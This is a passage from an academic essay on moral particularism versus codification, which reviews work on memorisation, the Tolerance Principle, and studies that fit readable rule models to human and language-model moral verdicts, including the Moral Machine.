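Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, used a more selective method. A general feature, such as the shape of a wing, affects the network's output for many examples, whereas a memorised label affects it for one. They therefore measured how sensitive the output was to each direction of change in the weights, averaged over many examples, and kept only the directions with the largest effects. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, this partly restored the true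 labels of the mislabelled images. The method separated general features from memorised labels most clearly when they measured sensitivity only on correctly labelled images, which requires knowing which labels are right. The separation broke down when they included the wrong labels and treated all the layers together.

The natural way to tell whether a moral verdict is a real exception or noise is to ask the same person again. Suppose a researcher asks three more times about a case where the person's verdict departs from the extracted rules. If the verdict was a slip that the person makes in one answer out of ten, the chance of getting it three more times is one in a thousand. If it was a considered exception that the person upholds 86% of the time, the chance is about 64%. These figures hold only if the answers are independent, so the researcher has to space out the questions or disguise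 them, as Boerstler and colleagues did. Verdicts that pass this test could also serve as the clean examples that Bernstein and colleagues' method needs.

### What curve does particularism predict?

Larger samples can reveal rare rules, and repeating questions can reveal slips, but neither can reveal a consideration that matters only in contexts the researcher hasn't sampled. Besides the promised yellow shoelaces, Tsu mentions doing something on a Tuesday, which can matter if the funeral of a friend who died saving your life is that day. Considerations can also lose their force. Causing pain normally counts against an act, but not when a nurse draws blood for a test, and lying isn't wrong in a game of bluff whose rules allow it.

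Particularism might predict a tail that never ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes particularists as believing that exceptions to principles are common. If so, any reasonably varied collection of cases should already contain many exceptions, and a wider range of cases should add more. A particularist who believes this should be surprised if ten rules matched people's considered verdicts on a varied collection almost perfectly.

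But a particularist can also accept that ordinary cases follow simple defaults. Tsu does not object to a hedged rule of thumb about promises, and he finds summary rules useful in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. A curve for ordinary cases could then flatten near its ceiling after a few rules. The exceptions would appear only in unusual contexts, which make up a small part of any set of cases drawn from everyday life.

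A series of curves could test this more cautious view, though a single curve cannot. A researcher would find the rules needed to match 95% of people's verdicts on ordinary promises, then add cases from a new context, such as wartime, and count how many more rules it takes to get back to 95%. The researcher would then add hospitals, promises between companies, and so on. To use invented figures, a generalist would expect the number of new rules to fall from perhaps 20 to 8, 3 and then 0, while a particularist would expect it to stay high, perhaps at 20, 18, 21 and 17. The verdicts in each new context should come from people, because a network trained on ordinary cases might just extend its usual pattern. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can help a network with new combinations of them, but that would not help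 with a consideration absent from its training data.

The test needs a control because the number of rules also grows when a researcher collects more cases of the same kind. Under the 1/i² list, 1,000 cases would involve about 44 different rules and 10,000 cases about 140. Under the 1/i^1.2 list, the figures would be about 420 and 2,900. The researcher should therefore measure how many rules an equal number of extra cases from the old context would add. Only growth beyond that would support the particularist.

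The shoelaces would not add to the count, since "do what you promised" already covers them. Tsu considers the reply that only the promise matters morally, and rejects it because the colour of the laces strikes him as morally significant too. He may be right, but the verdict still follows from the rule about promises. The blood test and the game of bluff support the particularist better, because they reverse the verdict we would expect from a rule about pain or lying. A generalist might cover both with one rule about consent. The particularist would then have to find cases where people consent and the act is still wrong, and show that these need more rules.

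If the number of new rules fell to zero, a particularist could still say that the next context would need more. To keep their view testable despite this reply, particularists could choose the contexts and write the cases themselves before seeing the rules. Each round that then needed no new rules would make the reply less convincing.

### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

Linguists have a similar problem with grammar. English speakers form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "googled", but they also say "went" and "sang". At some point, too many exceptions would leave learners with a list of verbs and no rule. The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact limit in 2016, which he calls the Tolerance Principle. A learner will generalise a rule that could apply to N different items only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

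e ≤ N / ln N.

For 1,000 verbs, the limit is about 145 exceptions.

The formula comes from an assumption about how the mind stores exceptions. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) explain in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* that a speaker first checks whether a word is a known exception and applies the rule only if it is not. When there are many exceptions, looking up every word in a list is quicker. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) states the principle as a conjecture that children choose whichever method has the shorter expected time.

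We can check this for 1,000 verbs. Suppose the i-th most common verb has a frequency proportional to 1/i, speakers search each list from the most common word down, and exceptions are used no more often than regular verbs. Searching the full list takes about 134 steps on average. With a rule and 145 exceptions, a regular verb takes 145 steps, because the speaker has to go through every exception first, and an irregular one takes about 26. The average is about 128, so using the rule is slightly faster. With 200 exceptions the average rises to 167, so searching the full list is faster.

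Experiments with children fit the principle quite well. Friedman and colleagues describe a study by Shi and Emond (2023), who played 14-month-old infants 16 sentences, most of which followed a rule about word order. The principle's limit for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions, and the infants generalised the rule when there were five exceptions but not six. In a study by Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016), children aged five to seven also followed the principle when learning an artificial language, whereas adults tended to reproduce the frequencies they had heard. The infant study is better evidence for a sharp threshold than for this formula, since a fixed limit of one third would also allow five exceptions out of 16 but not six.

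Other evidence counts against the principle. According to Yang, the number of different items matters, not how often the learner hears each one. Jarosz and colleagues (2025) found that both factors affected adults learning an artificial language. Friedman and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on made-up sentences with varying shares of exceptions. It often learned the rule even when the exceptions exceeded Yang's limit. Its accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at the limit, and it learned more when it saw the same sentences more often. The results were similar for a much simpler rule, that a string of sixteen digits should begin with 1.

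The principle's limit concerns how quickly a certain kind of learner can find an answer, not whether the verdicts have a pattern, so it can't be used to separate a rule with exceptions from a list. Under the principle, "breaking a promise is wrong" would count as a rule if it failed in 100 kinds of promise out of 1,000, but not if it failed in 200. Yet a 30-bit rule with 200 exceptions in 1,000 cases would still shorten the description of the verdicts by about a quarter. The reasoning behind the formula also doesn't apply to a network, which computes its verdict without searching a list of exceptions. If that is right, we would expect the gradual decline seen in the language model.

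Moral cases are also harder to count than verbs. Suppose a researcher distinguishes 1,000 kinds of promise and finds 150 exceptions, which is just over the limit. If the researcher instead groups them into 100 broader kinds, 15 of which are exceptions, the share of exceptions is still 15%, but it is now well under the limit of about 22 exceptions, so the rule passes. To apply the principle to morality, a researcher would first have to show which kinds people store in memory.

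The principle may be more useful for explaining what learners do when a rule fails. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) discusses German, which has five plural endings, none common enough for a rule to treat all the other nouns as exceptions. The learner therefore divides the nouns by gender and sound and looks for a rule within each group. Rules about promises could work the same way. If 250 of 1,000 kinds of promise are exceptions, no rule covers the whole domain. But if 500 of those kinds are promises between friends and only 50 of them are exceptions, that is well within the limit of 80 for a group that size. People could then follow a rule for promises between friends and judge the rest case by case.

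## What have measurements on moral judgements shown so far?

Researchers have trained several networks on moral verdicts, examined their internals and fitted readable models to the same data. Few of them set out to test whether morality has a code, so we have to infer what each result implies for a fidelity–complexity curve. The earliest study used a few hundred cases the researcher had constructed. Later studies used millions of choices by the public, but nearly all were about the same kind of accident.

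### Killing and allowing to die

In 2013 Guarini analysed a network he calls the Moral Case Classifier. It classifies cases in which one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also mention any of six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as freedom from an imposed burden. The network reads a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase it copies the values of its 24 hidden units (inner neurons) into a working memory and combines them with the next phrase. Its single output should be 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

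After the network has processed a case, the values of its 24 hidden units give a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini used a standard statistical method to find the directions in which the 326 points varied most. The first direction neatly separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, acting from revenge and making many innocent people suffer moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escaping an imposed burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

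The results were more puzzling for cases of killing to escape a burden. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who wakes up connected to a violinist and can get free only by letting him die. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, but killing for the same reason as impermissible. The network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible. But when he measured the distance from one such case to each group of points, adjusting for the groups' spread, it was closer to the permissible cases.

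Guarini explains this with contributory standards, which fix only the direction in which a feature counts: killing always counts against an act, and escaping a burden always counts for it. Escaping the burden has more influence on the hidden units, but the weights from those units to the output give killing more influence on the result. A holist could reply that "killing to escape a burden" counts as an indivisible whole. Guarini answers that this would not explain why the case lies between the two groups. He also replaced "kills" with a blank absent from the network's training data, and the network classified the remaining case, in which someone gains freedom from a burden, as permissible.

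This is fair evidence against the most extreme form of holism, in which the parts of a case make no contributions of their own. Dancy's more moderate holism lets a feature have a default direction that the context can reverse. Guarini argues against that view with thought experiments about people trapped in a cave, and the network provides no direct evidence about it. If none of the 59 training verdicts required a feature to change direction, we wouldn't expect the network to have learned such a change.

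The analysis doesn't provide a point on a curve either. Standards that state only whether a feature counts for or against an act can't decide a case with features on both sides, so a list of them is not yet a codification. Someone could turn it into one by giving each of the two actions, six motives and eight consequences a fixed weight and adding up the weights in each case, then measure its fidelity by counting how many of the network's 326 verdicts the totals reproduce. A good match would be informative because the network has about 800 weights, more than twice the number of cases. Guarini acknowledges that his cases are simple and that more complex systems may behave differently.

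### A learned principle in medical ethics

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had earlier extracted a rule from ethicists' verdicts without a neural network. Their program dealt with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or challenge it. The program learned that the worker should challenge the decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty not to harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good.

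Written as separate "and" rules, this principle has two rules of two conditions each, the same size as the rule in the promise network. The result shows that a learning program can find a compact, readable moral principle that nobody had given it. But the program received each case as a set of scores for how far each option satisfied or violated the duties, so people had already made the hardest judgements, such as whether a violation was "severe". The domain was also limited to a single choice between two responses, and a later version added only reminders to take medication.

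### Readable models of the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and asks which group it should spare. It collected roughly 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Of the work described here, theirs comes closest to drawing a fidelity–complexity curve for moral verdicts.

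They began with a readable model that gives each side a value,

value of a side = sum of (weight of each character × number of such characters) + sum of the weights of the principles that apply.

The 20 characters include a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. The two starting principles concern whether the car must swerve to save a side and whether that side's pedestrians are crossing illegally. The model turns the two sides' values into a probability, so that the higher a side's value, the more likely people are to save it.

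Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 weights on the same decisions. They then looked for dilemmas where the readable model disagreed most with the network, worked out what the model was missing, added terms for it and repeated the process.

Comparing the model with the network worked better than comparing it with people's raw answers, because the largest disagreements with the raw answers were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people were recorded as choosing to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% did so. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma, so it had evidently not learned the anomaly.

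In response to the first disagreements with the network, Agrawal and colleagues added six comparisons, such as humans against animals and old people against young ones. In later rounds, they added finer comparisons, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations with the car's direction and the crossing signal. The final model has 21 comparisons with nine terms each, plus the original 22 terms, for a total of 211 terms.

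The table gives the share of people's decisions that each model predicted correctly on dilemmas it was not trained on. The last column, AUC, is the chance that the model correctly ranks a random pair of decisions that went opposite ways. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The counts marked "about" assume that all 21 comparisons were in place by the second round.

| Model | Terms | Accuracy | AUC |
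|---|---|---|---|
| Two principles only | 2 | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Characters only | 20 | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Characters and principles | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Plus six comparisons | 28 | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Plus finer comparisons | about 43 | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Plus two-way combinations | about 127 | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Plus three-way combinations | 211 | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 weights | 76.8% | 0.833 |
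| Table of people's answers to each dilemma | one entry per dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The 22-term model was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network. Adding 189 terms closed that whole gap, and 84% of the gap in AUC. The first six added terms raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and the last 168 together raised it by another 0.4, or about 0.002 points each. Accuracy rises steeply up to 22 terms and only slightly after that.

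The ceiling is harder to locate. The table of people's answers scored 80.4%, but Agrawal and colleagues tested it on the same decisions they had used to build it. If only one person had seen a dilemma, the table would always "predict" that person's answer correctly. The true ceiling is therefore below 80.4%, by an unknown amount. If the naive guess is a coin flip, the 22-term model is at least 84% complete and the 211-term model at least 88%. The network scored no higher than 76.8%, which suggests that the ceiling may be close to that figure, but a better network might have scored higher.

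### Equal accuracy is not fidelity

These figures measure how often each model agrees with people, not how often the readable models agree with the network. Two models that each match 76.8% of people's decisions could disagree on up to 46.4% of them if they never made the same mistake. The real figure must be far lower, since Agrawal and colleagues kept correcting one model to fit the other. But where people are almost evenly split, a model loses hardly any accuracy by giving the opposite verdict to the network's, so we can't work out the fidelity from the accuracies alone.

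Some of the remaining differences were substantial. The largest was 43 percentage points in the first round and still 28 points in the last round they list. On the dilemma with the 28-point difference, the two models gave opposite verdicts. The readable model predicted that 56% of people would choose to kill one side, while the network predicted 28% and the recorded figure was 27%.

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, come closer to measuring fidelity itself. They trained a small transformer with about 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine decisions, and it matched 77.1% of people's choices in dilemmas outside its training data. Larger versions reached at most 77.5%. They then used comparisons between pairs of characters to derive a weight for each of 23 items in the network's input, nearly all of them characters. For each dilemma, they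 added up the weights on each side and recorded which side had the higher total.

The paper reports that the network agreed with this simple score on 92.1% of 350,000 test cases and disagreed on about 28,000. Always choosing the more common answer would have agreed on 77.7%, so the score covers about 65% of the distance from that baseline to perfect agreement. This gives one measured point on a fidelity–complexity curve, at a complexity of 23 weights, few enough to write on a sheet of paper.

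It is still unclear what decides those cases. The network may have learned comparisons like those between humans and animals, or it may have picked up irregularities that follow no general pattern. An easy first test would be to add the six comparisons from Agrawal and colleagues to the score. If that removed most of the disagreement, a model with about 30 terms would nearly reproduce the network.

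Goel and colleagues learned less from looking inside the network. They searched one layer for neurons that compute the score and found 45 out of 256. Switching these off lowered the network's agreement with the score by only 1.2 points, about 8% of its advantage over the baseline. So either most of the computation behind the score happens elsewhere, or the rest of the network can compensate for losing those neurons.

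### Six good concepts and 1,562 poor ones

Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more automatic method. It started with the characters, the two principles and combinations of two or three of these, then repeatedly dropped the features whose weights might be zero. As the number of features fell from 1,562 to 181, accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 75.9%. The 28-term model had higher accuracy (76.0%) and a higher AUC (0.823 compared with at most 0.819).

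The difference lies in the rule vocabulary. A rule that tests whether all the pedestrians on one side are human and all those on the other are animals has to take account of every character on both sides. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that their comparisons are at least as complex as combinations of 20 features, so a search limited to combinations of three can't express them. If they had tried only the automatic method, they would have seen performance level off below the network's and might have concluded that the remaining gap had no simple explanation. But six comparisons closed a third of the gap in accuracy and almost half of the gap in AUC.

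The neural network seems to have learned these comparisons without being given them. When Agrawal and colleagues supplied them as extra inputs, the network learned faster from small samples, but on large samples it performed almost the same with or without them. The comparisons were therefore a short description of something already in the network's weights, which nobody had stated until people examined the readable model's errors. The most important step in the extraction depended on a researcher recognising what a group of dilemmas had in common.

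*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) changes the vocabulary in another way, by treating a dilemma as a trade-off along a few abstract dimensions instead of giving every character an unrelated weight. The 20 characters differ in general attributes such as age, gender, social status, fitness and species, so two characters can share a weight for whatever they have in common. The model also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar values, and uses this to infer one person's principles from a few answers. This helps in drawing separate curves for individuals, because a typical visitor to the website answers only 13 questions, which are too few to estimate 22 weights without using other people's answers.

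### Exceptions that have rules

The later rounds of the Moral Machine modelling uncovered exceptions of the kind particularists describe. After Agrawal and colleagues added a principle favouring humans over animals, the model began to mispredict judgements about criminals, whom people were less willing to save. The researchers had to add separate terms for dilemmas between criminals and animals.

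To check that this exception was not an accident of the data, the researchers asked new participants to choose between saving a person and saving a dog. In one condition, 88% saved a homeless man but 65% saved a criminal. Criminals were saved less often than each of the other three kinds of people in every condition, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The exception reappeared in a fresh experiment, so it is neither a slip nor a memorised error.

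Children who cross the road illegally were another exception. When the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally, 66% of Moral Machine users saved her over an old woman. With an adult woman added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. A sum of fixed weights can't explain the change, since the two added women cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who is alone but hold an adult responsible for breaking the law.

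Particularists can fairly cite both patterns as examples of a consideration whose importance depends on context. But the researchers could state each pattern in a sentence and add it to the model, so such exceptions are evidence against a list of 22 fixed weights but not against codification. The small gains in the later rounds suggest that few important exceptions were left to find in this domain.

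However, this domain is very favourable to a generalist. Every dilemma is a choice between two groups of stock characters, and no other facts about them can matter because the website shows none. For example, no dilemma can depend on a promise that a pedestrian made to the driver. The readable models also predict the pooled choices of millions of people, which can be more regular than any one person's.

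### What people say about their own rules

Interviews can reveal considerations that a fixed set of questions leaves out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate a kidney. Each interviewee also chose between patients in three pairs. Two were difficult pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people often changed their answers when asked again. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

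Many of the interviewees used rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. Ten of the 20 transformed a feature before using it, for example by applying a threshold. One considered whether someone had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent would be an enormous loss for one child or for two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the risk of death became serious. Some ignored small differences in a feature, or let one feature matter only when another was present, such as counting dependents only if they were young.

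People also combined features in different ways. Some chose the patient who did better on the most important feature, while others gave each patient points. When Keswani and colleagues described several strategies, most people preferred one that assigned weights to the features, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. Four people changed their minds during the interview about whether something was relevant.

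Keswani and colleagues conclude from this that existing rule-based models are inadequate, and warn that covering all moral situations might take "an infeasibly large number of rules". They did not count rules or fit any, so the warning is a conjecture. Some of their own evidence suggests otherwise, since the strategies they could describe are short and each threshold adds only one condition. The number of rules grows mainly because different people need different ones. If a thousand people each followed ten rules of their own, a combined list could contain 10,000 rules even though each person's code was surveyable.

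The interviews are weaker evidence about whether those codes are complete. People gave these reasons for only three choices each, and someone's explanation of a choice may not describe what produced it. The researchers couldn't identify a strategy for a few participants, who might have been following something too complex to explain, or weighing each case on its merits as McDowell believes a good judge does. To find out, someone would have to write down each person's stated rules and test them against many more of that person's choices.

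### Sorting cases into contexts

A rule list could also be organised by context, with the same act judged differently in each. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks for such contexts automatically. They wrote 50 short scenarios for each of six acts, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest, and asked 101 people to respond to scenarios with blame, support or neither.

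For each act, the system goes through the scenarios in turn and compares the spread of responses with the spread in each context found so far. It adds the scenario to the closest context if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. It later merges contexts that have become alike. A language model then proposes yes-or-no features, worded without evaluative terms, that distinguish the contexts, and the system learns how much weight to give each feature. It can then assign a scenario to a context from its features and predict the usual response there. On average, its predictions matched the majority response in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that Morlat and colleagues simply asked for a verdict.

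Random guessing among the three possible responses would be right a third of the time, so 60% accuracy is real progress but leaves many scenarios unexplained. Some of the remaining error is probably noise. In one scenario, 58.8% of people supported the act, 23.5% were neutral and 17.6% blamed it, which corresponds to 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17. With so few people, a different sample could easily change the majority response in a closer case.

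The number of contexts is weak evidence of how many rules people follow, because it depends on how similar two sets of responses must be to count as the same. Morlat and colleagues chose the similarity thresholds by testing the system on artificial data with five known patterns. Stricter thresholds would give more contexts, so varying them and recording the accuracy each time would produce something like a fidelity–complexity curve.

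A context is also a group of scenarios that drew similar responses, and its members may have nothing else in common, like the two minerals called jade. The features are supposed to describe the group, but they need checking. In the scenario above, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The system lists "armed attacker" as a feature, although the story mentions no weapon or attack. That feature would make the shooting much easier to justify, so the language model had in effect changed the case before the readable part of the system judged it.

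### Changing the context of a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026) kept the act fixed and varied the circumstances. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family". They put the dilemmas to 22 language models, 60 times each, with different wordings and answer orders.

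Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not clearly depend on how strongly a model usually adhered to rules. A statistical fit across the 22 models was consistent with each variation adding a constant amount.

If context always worked like this, it would be easy to codify, since three extra weights would cover all three variations. But the constant shift is an average over many dilemmas, so it doesn't show that "your family" has the same effect in a dilemma about killing as in one about lying. A particularist would expect the effect to differ. The shifts also share a direction partly because the study used only variations that strengthened the case for breaking the rule. To look for reversals, researchers would need variations in which the same fact should sometimes count the other way. For example, being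 related to a job applicant is a reason for an interviewer to stand aside rather than to help.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People responded most to personal relationships (a shift of 12.2 points) and least to explicit benefits (8.3 points), whereas most of the language models responded most to explicit benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it reacted to changes as they did. One older model agreed with the human verdicts in only 35% of the scenarios, yet its shifts for two of the three variations followed the human pattern more closely than those of models that agreed more often. Pairs of cases that differ in one respect would show whether a surrogate also matches verdicts but reacts differently to changes, so a moral test set should include many such pairs.

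### Too long, missed or missing?

None of these studies plots fidelity against the number of rules for a network that judges a wide range of moral cases. Agrawal and colleagues could have plotted such a curve for road accidents. They had a network and seven readable models of increasing size, but they scored the models only against people's verdicts, not the network's.

Their results are most informative about methods that miss a rule. The automatic search used the same decisions as the researchers' own comparisons, and it fell short only because it could not express the right concepts. That limitation is the first explanation to consider for a low plateau in moral data.

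The Moral Machine results give a rough picture of model length in one narrow domain. Nobody could add up 211 weights in their head while deciding whom to save, so the full model is not surveyable in Guarini's sense. Yet the 22-term model is only 1.2 points less accurate, and a person could at least read it and check each weight. The part of people's pooled judgement that is too complicated to use is therefore small here, unless the network also failed to capture much of that judgement. These studies have no comparable figures for friendship, promises or work, and the prediction by Keswani and colleagues remains untested.

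The existing results also cannot show that a codification is absent in the strong sense, because the Moral Machine allows only finitely many dilemmas. Absence in the weak sense can be tested there, and the evidence on average accuracy is against it, because 211 weights are a tiny description compared with a list of millions of verdicts. A particularist can accept this fairly easily, since the website's designers chose every feature that the dilemmas contain.
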